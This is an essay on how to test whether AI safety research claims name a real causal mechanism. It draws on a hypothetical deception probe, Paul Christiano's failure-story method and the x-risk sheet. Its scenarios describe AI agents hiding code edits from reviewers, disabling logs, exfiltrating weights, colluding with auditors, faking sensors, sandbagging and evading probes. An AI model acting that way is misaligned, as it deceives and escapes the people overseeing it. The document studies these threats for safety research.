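# Tests for whether a claim of AI safety relevance names a real mechanism

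## What a claim of safety relevance is, and four ways to test it

AI safety research aims to lower the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. Some of it studies the inner workings of neural networks, some tests models before release, and some looks for better ways to train them. Little of this work prevents harm directly. Researchers publish findings in the hope of making later systems safer, often systems that nobody has built yet. Papers and grant proposals therefore tend to include a sentence or two on why the work is important for safety, and it matters a good deal whether the reason given is real.

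*Whose Safety* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals, accounts for 34.9% of them. Only 0.8% of the papers draw on deployed systems. Most of the rest need an argument to connect their results to a safer world.

One such argument is "understanding models will make them safer." Few people would disagree with it, and nobody could check it. A researcher who works on one particular tool, a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception, could write something longer:

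1. Some future AI agent will deceive its developers on purpose, and serious harm will follow if nobody notices.
2. While it does so, its internal activity will differ from that of an honest agent.
3. A probe that researchers train on today's examples will pick up the difference in that later agent.
4. The developer will run the probe while the agent works, and an alert will reach somebody with the authority to stop it.
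5. That person will stop the agent in time, and would not have done so without the alert.

The longer version may well be wrong, but people with different expertise can check each of the five places where it could be wrong, whereas the one-line version gives them nothing specific to check. An engineer who has run a monitoring team can ask who receives the alert at night. A specialist can ask about the examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) does this, and argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

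### Terms

A *research agenda*, such as interpretability, is a line of research with a shared goal and method. A *relevance claim* is a statement that an agenda would reduce the risk of serious harm from AI. The *mechanism* behind the claim is the chain of causes, with each link stated, by which the agenda's results would lead to a safer outcome. Both versions above are relevance claims, but only the five-step one includes a mechanism.

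A *failure scenario* is a concrete sequence of events that ends in serious harm from an AI system. A *threat model* describes more generally how a kind of harm comes about, including who or what causes it, by what route and under what conditions. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which covers how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which covers how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah adds that both should be about the same kind of system. It is easy to leave one of them out. For example, *Threat Model Literature Review*, which lists strengths and weaknesses of several well-known threat models, faults Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model and says it is hard to draw concrete research questions from the report.

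A *theory of change* is an account of how a piece of work leads to its intended effect. Alignment writers also call it a "theory of impact." The intended effect need not be safety. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide to planning research projects, lists building the researcher's own skills and raising the profile of a field among the possible effects. A student project can therefore have an excellent theory of change without having a mechanism for improving safety.

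*Backchaining* means choosing research by reasoning backwards from a desired outcome, or from a threat, to what somebody must do now. *Forward-chaining* means following promising findings without deciding in advance how they will be used. Effective Thesis recommends backchaining for well-defined problems, such as developing a vaccine against a specific disease, partly because it discourages wishful thinking about what a favourite question could achieve. It leans towards forward-chaining for young fields whose later problems are hard to foresee. AI safety has some well-defined problems and some that are hard to foresee, which is one reason people disagree about how strict any test of relevance should be.

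### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Philosophers of science have also written about mechanisms, mostly with biology in mind. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as parts, or "entities", and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce an end state from a starting state. When one nerve cell signals to another, the parts include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are release, diffusion and binding. The organisation includes the cells being close enough together for the molecules to cross. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows represent the activities that explain how each step leads to the next. If nobody can name the activity an arrow represents, the explanation has a gap there.

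A relevance claim most easily leaves out how the parts of a mechanism are organised. A good probe, a conscientious engineer and a company that cares about safety prevent nothing if the alert arrives a day late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses organisation to distinguish a mechanism from a mere aggregate. It also reports that philosophers have settled on a looser definition, which no longer requires regularity and so includes mechanisms that work only once. That definition suits safety research, where the event to prevent may happen only once.

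Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates models that explain from models that leave out crucial details or hide them behind filler terms. Craver places accounts of a mechanism on a scale from a mechanism sketch, which describes some parts and activities but has gaps, to an ideally complete description, which would be too unwieldy to use. Gaps are acceptable if the author marks them with a black box or a question mark. They become a problem when words like "encode," "process" and "represent" stand for an activity that nobody has identified and people forget that the words are placeholders. Such words "veil failures of understanding." Safety writing has its own filler terms, including "monitor," "inform," "enable oversight" and "understanding."

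A complete account can also be false. Machamer and colleagues describe two diagrams from the early 1950s of how cells make proteins. Paul Zamecnik's, from 1953, showed the energy source and the site of the work but no step that put the amino acids in order, so it was an incomplete sketch. James Watson's, from 1954, included such a step, in which the amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes along a strand of RNA. His diagram was intelligible and fitted the evidence of the time, and rereading it would not have exposed its error. Biochemists then found that the RNA at the site of protein synthesis hardly varies between species whose DNA differs greatly, so it could not supply the different orderings that different proteins need.

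Medicine has dealt with this by asking for a second kind of evidence. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, holds that a causal claim normally requires establishing both a mechanism and an appropriate correlation between cause and effect. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) is more permissive. It accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence that a treatment works if the chain has no gaps and the reasoner has allowed for complexity. Safety researchers seldom have the correlation, because the worst harms have not happened and nobody can compare how often they occur with and without a given line of research. Claims of safety relevance therefore depend mostly on the mechanism, which makes it worth some effort to check.

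### Four tests on one project

Suppose three researchers have six months, a model with downloadable weights and a plan to build a deception probe. Their plan follows the technique in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, who give a model a factual statement about, say, blue whales, once under an instruction to pretend to be honest and once under an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They record the model's internal activity as it processes the statement, discarding the last five tokens (word fragments) so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. Then they fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received and use it to give any new response a deception score. The imaginary team's claim of safety relevance is that its probe "will let developers monitor models for deception."

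*Can you walk through a concrete failure, event by event, to the point where the research changes the outcome?* The team might pass with this story. A company's coding agent has picked up a goal that its developers never intended. It edits the software that logs what the company's other agents do, so that some actions leave no trace, and it describes the edit to a busy reviewer as a speed improvement. The description scores high on the probe, so the edit goes to a second engineer, who finds the gap in the logging. Without the probe, the reviewer approves the edit, and over the next month agents copy the model to an outside server without anyone noticing. An answer like "a misaligned AI tries to deceive us and the probe catches it" would fail, because "catches" doesn't explain how the probe changes the outcome.

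Paul Christiano's method of telling a failure story step by step is a similar test. *Defusing AGI Danger* uses the example of a bomb to explain why the detail helps. Once someone has spelled out how the explosion would hurt people, from the timer to the shrapnel to the unshielded bystanders, breaking any one step prevents the harm. The essay also warns that the story may be the wrong one. Someone who fears an AI that rewrites its own code to remove its constraints can build safeguards against exactly that and leave the real danger in place.

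*Which decision would the results alter, and who makes it?* The team could answer that the company's head of deployment will decide in May whether the agent may merge code without human review. She will allow it, and keep the probe running, if the probe catches nine in ten of the deceptive edits that testers plant and raises no more false alarms than two engineers can check in a day. Otherwise human review stays. The team would fail this test by answering that the results "will inform the field's understanding of deception," because that answer names no one who decides anything and would be equally true of any result. Effective Thesis likewise expects little impact from research that could not inform anyone's actions, but it counts the researcher's future self among the people who might act. Nearly every project would pass by that standard, since every result affects what its author does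 next, so a relevance claim also requires that the harm depend on the decision.

*What finding would show that the research does not help in the way you say?* An *irrelevance finding* is a result of this kind that you state in advance. The usual measure for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one; guessing gives 0.5. An answer that passes is "We freeze the probe in March and test it in April on transcripts of the agent hiding mistakes in real coding work. If its AUC is below 0.8, or if it flags nothing that a second model misses when reading the same transcripts, our claim is wrong." An answer that fails is "If the probe doesn't work, we'll have learned that deception is complicated, which is useful too."

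A passing answer has to be this detailed because a probe's score can depend heavily on the dataset and the procedure. The generic probe that Natarajan and colleagues used as a baseline scored 0.984 on a dataset in which prompts explicitly tell the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. A team that picks its dataset after seeing the results can report either number. The choice of procedure matters as much. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes two probes that both scored perfectly on ordinary held-out examples. On the same set of harder trials, the probe that researchers had refitted for the new condition scored 0.080, while the frozen one scored 0.986.

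Even then, the team is testing on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real safety goal. Smith and colleagues doubt that current proxies for deception capture the kind that matters. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may just be responding by reflex. The serious worry is a system that deceives as a poker player bluffs, because of what it expects the other side to believe. A method's score on the first kind of model, good or bad, may be weak evidence of how it would perform on the second.

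*If you began with the threat and worked backwards, would you arrive at this project?* Say the threat is an agent that hides its code changes from reviewers. The company could take away the agent's write access, but then it would have no product. A second model could read the agent's explanations, but that fails if the agent writes convincingly. The team therefore needs a signal other than the text, which a probe could provide, but the probe has to detect concealment in coding work. The project no longer involves blue whales and is somewhat different from the one the team started with. Natarajan and colleagues give much the same advice, which is to define the threat model and then match the probe to it. On a dataset of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, the best of their matched concealment probes scored 0.657, compared with 0.518 for the generic probe. However, they picked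 the best probe after seeing the scores, and 0.657 is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

An answer can start from a real threat and still fail. For example, chatbots that flatter vulnerable users may feed their delusions. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and correct it with ordinary training. Working back from this threat therefore doesn't lead to a deception probe, even though flattery is a sort of deception.

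### Three ways for a claim to be wrong

A relevance claim can fail because there is no mechanism. For example, the probe might respond to fiction and role-play and have no connection with an intent to deceive.

A mechanism can also be real but too small to matter. For example, the probe may work, but a cheap monitor that reads the agent's text may already catch 98 of every 100 cases. The size of the effect also depends on how many other routes to disaster remain open. *Defusing AGI Danger* says that, for someone who expects disaster by default, blocking a single argument for danger is like checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program for bugs.

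The third possibility is that the mechanism is real but its net effect is harmful. For example, a company might train its agent against the probe until the agent deceives without triggering it.

The four tests differ a good deal in which of these errors they can detect.

| Test | No mechanism | Too small to matter | Harmful on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a failure | Yes, if a step is missing; no, if every step is coherent and one is false | Barely: a story shows that the research could matter, not how often | Only if somebody also writes the story in which the research makes things worse |
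| Name a decision | Only at the end of the chain, since a useless probe can still sway a decision | In part: a trivial decision points to a trivial effect | Yes, if the answer says which way the decision moves |
| State an irrelevance finding | Yes, once somebody runs the experiment, and this includes coherent but false steps | Yes, if the finding sets a margin over existing safeguards | Rarely: most such findings describe a failure to help |
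| Work back from a threat | In part: it exposes a tool for the wrong harm | Yes, by comparison with other ways to block the same threat | Seldom: side effects on other threats stay out of view |

The four tests cover harm less well than the other two. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked participants which research direction would most reduce existential risk, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. None of the four tests includes that last question. The test that requires naming a decision comes closest, because a decision can make things safer or less safe. In the passing answer above, the company lets the agent merge code without human review if the probe scores well on planted examples. If the agent's own deceptions look different from the planted ones, the company will have replaced human review with a probe that doesn't detect them.

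## Paul Christiano's method of telling a failure story step by step

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, known for earlier work on training models from human feedback, has based a research method on something close to the first test, which is to walk through a concrete failure. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes his search for a way to train AI systems without "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. Whether a training technique avoids this usually depends on things nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a technique that works however those facts turn out. He also wants it to be competitive, so that developers who adopt it don't fall behind those who don't.

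The method is a loop:

1. Propose an algorithm for training an AI system.
2. Look for any plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system, or an uncompetitive one.
3. Fill in the details of the story. If they contradict each other, or contradict something known about the world, repair the story or drop it.
4. If the story holds, change the algorithm or replace it, and start again.

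Christiano treats even a far-fetched failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, and one plausible story is enough to rule out an algorithm. When he can't think of a story, he makes the algorithm more concrete, because flaws are easier to find in a precise proposal than in a vague one. When every algorithm seems to fail, he examines the stories in more detail, and he may add an explicit assumption about the world that excludes some of them. The work can succeed in two ways. An algorithm may be left with no plausible failure story, in which case people should build it and test it. Or the failures may lead to a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which would at least show where the difficulty lies.

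### Three rounds of the loop

Christiano's worked example begins with an AI that watches the world through cameras and controls motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and another model learns to predict the scores. The AI then searches for plans whose videos would score well.

In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the people doing the scoring understand. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents but people cannot see. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras, and a faked video can look better than any real future, so the search settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and produces the fake. Christiano then adds details to see whether the story still makes sense. Perhaps the AI was designing a computing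 cluster. It changes some configuration files to leave a security hole, sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and corrupts the cluster's performance benchmarks. None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows, so he keeps the story and looks for a better algorithm.

A plan that no human could understand is hard to picture, so one commenter retold the story with dim-witted goblins as the evaluators and an AI of ordinary human intelligence. The goblins want furniture assembled and reward any video in which more furniture appears, but they lose track of objects they can't see. The AI turns its cameras off, drags in furniture from the office next door and collects the reward. The goblins conclude that their machine creates furniture by magic, and they keep refilling the other office without understanding why its furniture disappears.

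The obvious fix is to give the human evaluators AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification and AI safety via debate are versions of this idea. In Christiano's failure story for this whole family of methods, the AI learned its model of the world by fitting a huge number of candidate models to a huge amount of video, a process too large to split into pieces that an assistant could check. The resulting model also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, and those predictions are worth money. Developers therefore have to use the model to stay competitive, but they have no way to tell whether a plan relies on off-camera events that end in hacked cameras.

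The next proposal, imitative generalization, restricts the search to models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. The search looks for a model that seems plausible to the person and also lets the person predict the video. In rough notation, it maximises

log P(model) + log P(video | model),

where the first term measures how plausible the model is in advance and the second how well it predicts. Now suppose that the AI has learned to simulate the world atom by atom and can read the video data straight off the simulation. Any model that lets a person predict the video equally well must contain all the same facts about atoms. Adding the facts people care about, such as which atoms make up a person or a camera, lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The search has no reason to include them.

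When Christiano examined this story closely, he found that it couldn't happen as written, because a computer cannot run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The AI has to treat some of the world approximately, but it can still do so with concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or just alien, and then the same facts are missing. He decided that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to work on the algorithm. An objection can rule out one version of a story and leave the underlying worry mostly intact, and he would not have learned whether this one did without writing the details down.

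In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible failure story. This is not an estimate of the chance that AI will turn out safe. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected the practical work to be orders of magnitude larger, and he thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. He said his optimism rested mostly on a "soup" of intuitions.

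Ben Pace, reviewing the post on the forum LessWrong, saw the proposals in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as the next round. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, published that report at the end of the year. The report is about how to train a model to report what it knows about events the cameras don't show, the problem that stalled the earlier proposals. It alternates between a "builder" who proposes training strategies and a "breaker" who describes how each could fail, and leaves the problem unsolved. The centre later worked on heuristic arguments, an attempt to formalise explanations of why a network behaves as it does.

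### Objections in the comments

Christiano says one advantage of the method is speed, because it is often easier to think of one failure than to work out how an algorithm behaves in practice. A commenter on *My research methodology* found this misleading. Showing that an algorithm is safe means ruling out every plausible failure story, and that would presumably require understanding the algorithm's behaviour, which is the work the method was supposed to avoid. The same commenter worried that solutions to toy cases would fail on real ones.

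Christiano replied that these problems arise late. The work moves quickly as long as a single failure story or toy case is enough to break each new algorithm. Once failure stories become hard to find, researchers have to argue that none can exist. He suspected that an algorithm that got that far would have the right basic shape, but called it an open question how close it would be to working. He also argued that a technique that fails for simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work for complicated ones, because he knew of no technique that relies on the thinking being complex. This is a good reason to reject an algorithm that fails a toy case. Passing is much weaker evidence that an algorithm will work, and Christiano accepted that some algorithms may work for simple thinking and fail for complex thinking.

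Another commenter asked what "plausible" means, since a very loose standard would turn the method into ordinary paranoia and a strict one would make it a study of likely failures. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He was content for the best remaining failure story to become less and less plausible over time. Rohin Shah, who was broadly in favour of the method, had trouble with the same point and offered a story that seems to defeat any algorithm:

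- Developers train a model with algorithm A and fail to consider circumstance C.
- The model learns a rule H that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in C.
- C happens, and so does a disaster.

Christiano said that he basically starts from a story like this one, then asks what about H and C makes the AI kill anybody. He adds detail in one direction after another, up to a limit, before conceding that the story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah did not expect to be able to reproduce his judgement. Among relevance claims, the equivalent of Shah's story is "the probe catches it", which would fit any agenda with a change to the tool's name.

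Cryptographic systems with security proofs have turned out to be breakable, and Wei Dai asked why this history had not made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance, and that practitioners mostly have other priorities. He added that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

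### Testing an agenda instead of an algorithm

Christiano's method looks for counterexamples to the claim that an algorithm avoids egregious misalignment in every plausible situation, so a single plausible failure refutes the claim. A story in which a research agenda prevents a disaster, however, shows only that the agenda would help in some situation, and nearly any work can meet that standard. For example, a better keyboard might let an engineer type a shutdown command two seconds faster. Allowing far-fetched stories therefore makes the method a strict test of algorithms but a very weak test of an agenda's relevance to safety.

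An algorithm is also in the story from the beginning, because it produced the AI that causes the trouble. An agenda produces papers and tools, but somebody has to read the papers, and build, install and pay attention to the tools. The person telling the story therefore has to find the step where the agenda's results change what somebody or the system does, then retell the story without those results and see whether it ends differently.

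The second telling is easy to get wrong, because other people would not stand still. Take the imaginary team with its deception probe. If the team had never existed, another group might have published the same probe four months later. What matters is the difference

P(harm without the team's work) − P(harm with it).

Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster by the route in the team's story, and the probe would prevent half of those disasters. The probe then appears to reduce the risk by five percentage points. But if there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have built an equally good probe in time, the team's contribution is one point. Reducing the risk of a catastrophe by one point is still a great deal for six months' work, but the team would have claimed five times its actual contribution.

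### A probe in Christiano's failure story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) is a long story that is useful for practice because Christiano did not write it to advertise an agenda. "Outer" alignment concerns whether people are training a system towards the right objective, rather than whether the system adopts that objective. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than Christiano expects. He places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

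The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, write code, choose investments and design drones, and people can more or less follow what is going on. As the designs become too complicated to evaluate, people start judging them by results. Some embarrassing failures follow. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to produce an impressive quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine from outside. People fix each problem by penalising the AI when they find out and by adding more cameras, audits and cross-checks.

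Many people are frightened by now, but no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Meanwhile life is getting better, and the safeguards become as incomprehensible as everything else. AI watchdogs still issue warnings, but nobody can tell which are real. An auditor that developers trained to be sceptical always reports a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms people would understand. Other auditors report that all is well. Eventually the systems for detecting trouble fail completely. Machines destroy sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of good news, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

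Now put the deception probe into the story. The following table is an illustration, and its verdicts on the probe are not Christiano's.

| Stage | What the probe could change | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The boom begins | Little, since people can still check most of the work | The same |
| A factory and its auditors inflate a report | It could expose the collusion weeks earlier | People find out later and correct the figures |
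| No country dares to stop alone | Very little, since people already know about the danger | The same |
| AI auditors contradict each other | It might show which auditor is concealing something | People go on ignoring the warnings |
| Machines disable the sensors | Nothing, if machines also control the channel that carries the alert | The same |

The probe acts at two stages of the story. It hardly matters at the earlier one, because people catch the factory anyway. It may even do harm there, since each failure people repair makes them more willing to hand over the next task. If the probe exposes the collusion in a week instead of three months, the part of the story that people can't understand may arrive sooner.

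The auditors' work is the only remaining step where the probe could help, and three conditions would have to hold. First, the probe, which researchers fitted to examples they could label, would have to work on systems whose concepts nobody shares. Second, developers would have to keep its score out of training, although in the story they turn almost every other sign of trouble into a penalty. Third, somebody would have to be able to close a factory because of an alert, at a time when closing factories means falling behind.

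There may also be no lie for the probe to find. In Christiano's main version, the AI systems keep trying to make things look good by the standards of their training, so an auditor that reports "no problem" may never have worked out whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. A deception probe better fits one of his variations, in which an AI with an unrelated goal behaves well during training to gain power later. He thinks such variations offer more technical ways to avoid failure, but extra sensors would do much less to fix the problem. The team should probably tell the story with the power-seeking AI instead, and then it has to argue that such an AI is likely.

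Even if the probe works on the auditors, a better one may well exist by that stage of the story, because a huge amount of alignment research is going on, much of it by powerful AI assistants. Christiano says he didn't choose a story in which alignment work done in advance is particularly valuable. He suspects it would be only if AI takes off much faster or society responds much worse. His story takes roughly three years to get from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one, and his own guess is somewhere between three years and thirty. The team could legitimately shorten this to three months, so that nobody has time to invent anything and people must use existing tools. But the relevance claim would then depend on a very fast takeoff, an assumption missing from the original claim that "our probe will let developers monitor models for deception".

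### What happens when people spell out the steps

A walk-through takes its author an afternoon or so, and psychologists have some evidence on whether the exercise improves judgement. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil began this line of research in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, and when they later rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

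Wilson recounts in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that the participants had first seen sample explanations of a crossbow that would merit a 1, a 4 and a 7, so they already knew what a good explanation was. Their ratings fell little or not at all for facts, procedures and the plots of films. The overconfidence was mostly about causal mechanisms, which a relevance claim needs.

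People may overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. A safety researcher can likewise know what a deception probe is for, and what it scores on every dataset, without knowing how a high score would lead anybody to stop an agent. Psychologists have found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that it affects scientists' explanations.

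Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tried the procedure on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Policies are closer to AI safety because people argue for them and have a stake in them. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies and explained how two of them work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The 87 who stated their positions both before and after explaining became slightly more moderate, moving from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme).

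The analysis of the second experiment included 47 people who explained how a policy works and 65 who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. As in the first experiment, the explainers became more moderate, but the people who listed reasons did not. In a third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those who had started with the strongest views, the explainers were less likely to donate than the people who had listed reasons.

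The finding that explaining a policy makes people's positions less extreme has not held up well. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports preregistered replications of the later two experiments, with samples of 306, 405 and 343. Participants again rated their own understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Walker and colleagues (2023), whose result appears in FORRT's atlas of replications, found that positions were *more* extreme when people articulated their understanding of a policy. A walk-through explains a mechanism, whereas a typical paragraph on why a paper matters for safety lists reasons. These results weaken the case for expecting that writing a walk-through will make its author less attached to the claim.

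So an advocate who writes out the steps may well admit to understanding the mechanism less than they thought, yet believe in the agenda as firmly as before. That admission can also reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a problem with the mechanism. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people explain one thing and then rate their understanding of several. After trying to explain a zipper, participants gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. In the second of the three experiments, which had 327 participants, a control group explained nothing and instead copied out a description of a room. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much. Wilson objects that participants re-rated everything on a single page, which invites comparison between the items, but also found that the drop spread to devices participants had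 not explained. A researcher who feels less sure after writing out the steps has therefore not necessarily found a weak one. The written steps, which other people can read, are better evidence than the researcher's feelings about them.

Adding detail to a failure story can make it easier to believe without making it more likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In one, professional forecasters at a 1982 congress estimated the chance of an event in the following year. Some considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others considered a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. But both events together can't be more likely than the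 suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

A good walk-through gives causes at every step, as the probe team's story does with its busy reviewer. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Christiano can mostly ignore the lower probability, because his stories need only be possible enough to rule an algorithm out. But anyone who claims that an agenda *reduces risk* has to consider how likely the story is, because the size of the reduction depends on it.

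Vivid prose can oversell an agenda. One remedy is to estimate the probability of each link in the story, assuming that the earlier links hold, and then multiply the estimates. Five links at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is lower than most people would guess from reading the story. But this covers only one route, and a probe might also help in other stories, so an estimate that leaves them out can undersell the agenda.

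None of these experiments had researchers judge their own agendas, so applying the results to a walk-through by an agenda's advocate is partly guesswork. Still, the method looks unpromising in that case, because the advocate picks the story, probably keeps the same opinion after writing it, and gives the reader a sequence of events whose detail makes it seem more likely. Questionnaires that ask authors for a scenario put them in the same position.

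Christiano avoids some of the trouble by attacking his own proposals, whereas an advocate who tells a story in which the agenda prevents disaster is defending theirs. To make the exercise as demanding as Christiano's, a critic should write a story in which the research succeeds and disaster follows anyway. For instance, the probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 and the company installs it. On a Friday evening, it flags the agent's edit along with 40 harmless ones. The engineer on duty clears the queue by approving everything from teams she knows, and by Monday the agent's weights are on an outside server. The team then has to find a step in the story that could not happen, or change the project to prevent the failure.

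## A questionnaire that asks each paper for a catastrophe it could prevent

Christiano writes failure stories to attack his own proposals. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask other researchers to write one in support of a finished paper. Their "x-risk sheet" is a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their work lowers existential risk (x-risk), a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. These researchers complete the sheet and print it as an appendix to their paper.

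The sheet has 15 questions. Seven need a written answer and eight are boxes, where a tick is usually a bad sign.

| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| How the work would lower the risk | 1: how the authors intend it to do so; 2: which hazards or failures it affects directly; 3: which contributing factors it affects indirectly |
| What is at stake | 4: a future scenario in which the research could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life or, if none applies, be highly beneficial |
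| Whether the work will hold up and find users | Box 5: the result is fragile; box 6: no practical system could ever do the task much better than humans; box 7: the approach relies on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability; box 8: it trades off against capabilities or economic value |
| Whether it advances safety more than capabilities | 9: how it does so; 10: one way it hastens general capabilities or existential risk; box 11: it makes progress on ordinary capabilities tasks; box 12: it helps with general goals such as reasoning or efficiency; box 13: in people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill; box 14: it advances safety by advancing capabilities |
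| Anything else | 15: clarifications and uncertainties |

Box 6 is there because if no system could ever do a task much better than people, a human-level AI would do it about as well as anything can, and today's research on it may become redundant. Box 7 partly reflects Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods built on human expertise tend to lose to general methods that use more computation. Box 8 is there because companies under competitive pressure may refuse a safety measure that makes their product worse, unless a regulator requires it.

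Questions 9 to 14 deal with a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or by becoming more accurate in general, and a more accurate model may be more dangerous in other ways. They therefore advise researchers to measure both the safety property they want to improve and general ability, using a measure such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. If the safety property improves and general ability barely changes, the case for a safety gain is much clearer.

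These six questions are the sheet's best addition to the four tests, which mostly miss research that does harm on balance. The sheet is otherwise looser than the tests. Question 4 asks for a catastrophe but accepts a merely beneficial scenario if none applies. Authors need not identify the event their research would change or say who would decide anything differently. They also need not name a finding that would show their work to be irrelevant, since the guidance on questions 1 and 9 only suggests that they consider saying what would change their minds. The sheet includes a warning that no single answer settles whether the work is relevant.

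### Why indirect effects count

Some of this looseness is deliberate. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to making every researcher show a direct link between their work and a failure. Older methods of accident analysis looked for a "root cause" that set off a chain of events leading to disaster. They argue that modern safety engineers have found that such chains leave out feedback loops, multiple causes and conditions like a poor safety culture or pressure to hurry. Reasoning backwards from the failure misses the same things. This is an argument against the first and fourth tests, at least in their strictest form.

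One of their examples is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour in an AI system. A better detector may not fix any particular failure, but it can reduce alarm fatigue, so that operators are less likely to ignore a warning. That seems right, and a rule that excluded such work would be bad. But somebody can still check the steps of an indirect effect, such as whether the new detector raises fewer false alarms and whether operators then respond to more of the real ones.

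The sheet doesn't ask for those steps. The guidance on question 3 lists more than thirty contributing factors, including standards, audits, documentation and safety culture, and authors can answer by copying from the list. One completed example lists "defense in depth, safety feature costs" and two other items, with almost no explanation of how the paper would affect any of them.

### The sheet for adversarial training

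That example is one of five sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in for papers already in print. It concerns *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry and colleagues. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training has the classifier practise on the worst changes of this kind. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of

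max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε.

Here L is the classifier's error, δ is the change to the image and ε is the largest change allowed. An ℓp norm, one of a family of standard distance measures, gives the size of δ. With one of these norms, ε limits how much any single pixel can change.

The sheet links this to existential risk through *proxy misspecification*. An advanced AI may pursue a measurable objective that only approximates what people value. It will then search for ways to score well without doing what they want, much as an attacker searches for pixels that fool a classifier. An objective that was robust to attack would be harder for the AI to game. The sheet supports some steps of this argument much better than others.

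| Link | Support in the sheet |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool | Argued from the paper's results, including results against attackers who can see inside the network |
| An AI with a flawed objective acts like such an attacker | Asserted by analogy |
| The method will also work on objectives | Asserted, provided that somebody finds a suitable measure of distance |
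| Developers will accept the cost | Hoped for, with an admission that most real-world image classification does without the method |
| Gaming the objective could be catastrophic | Asserted for an AI with significant power over human lives |

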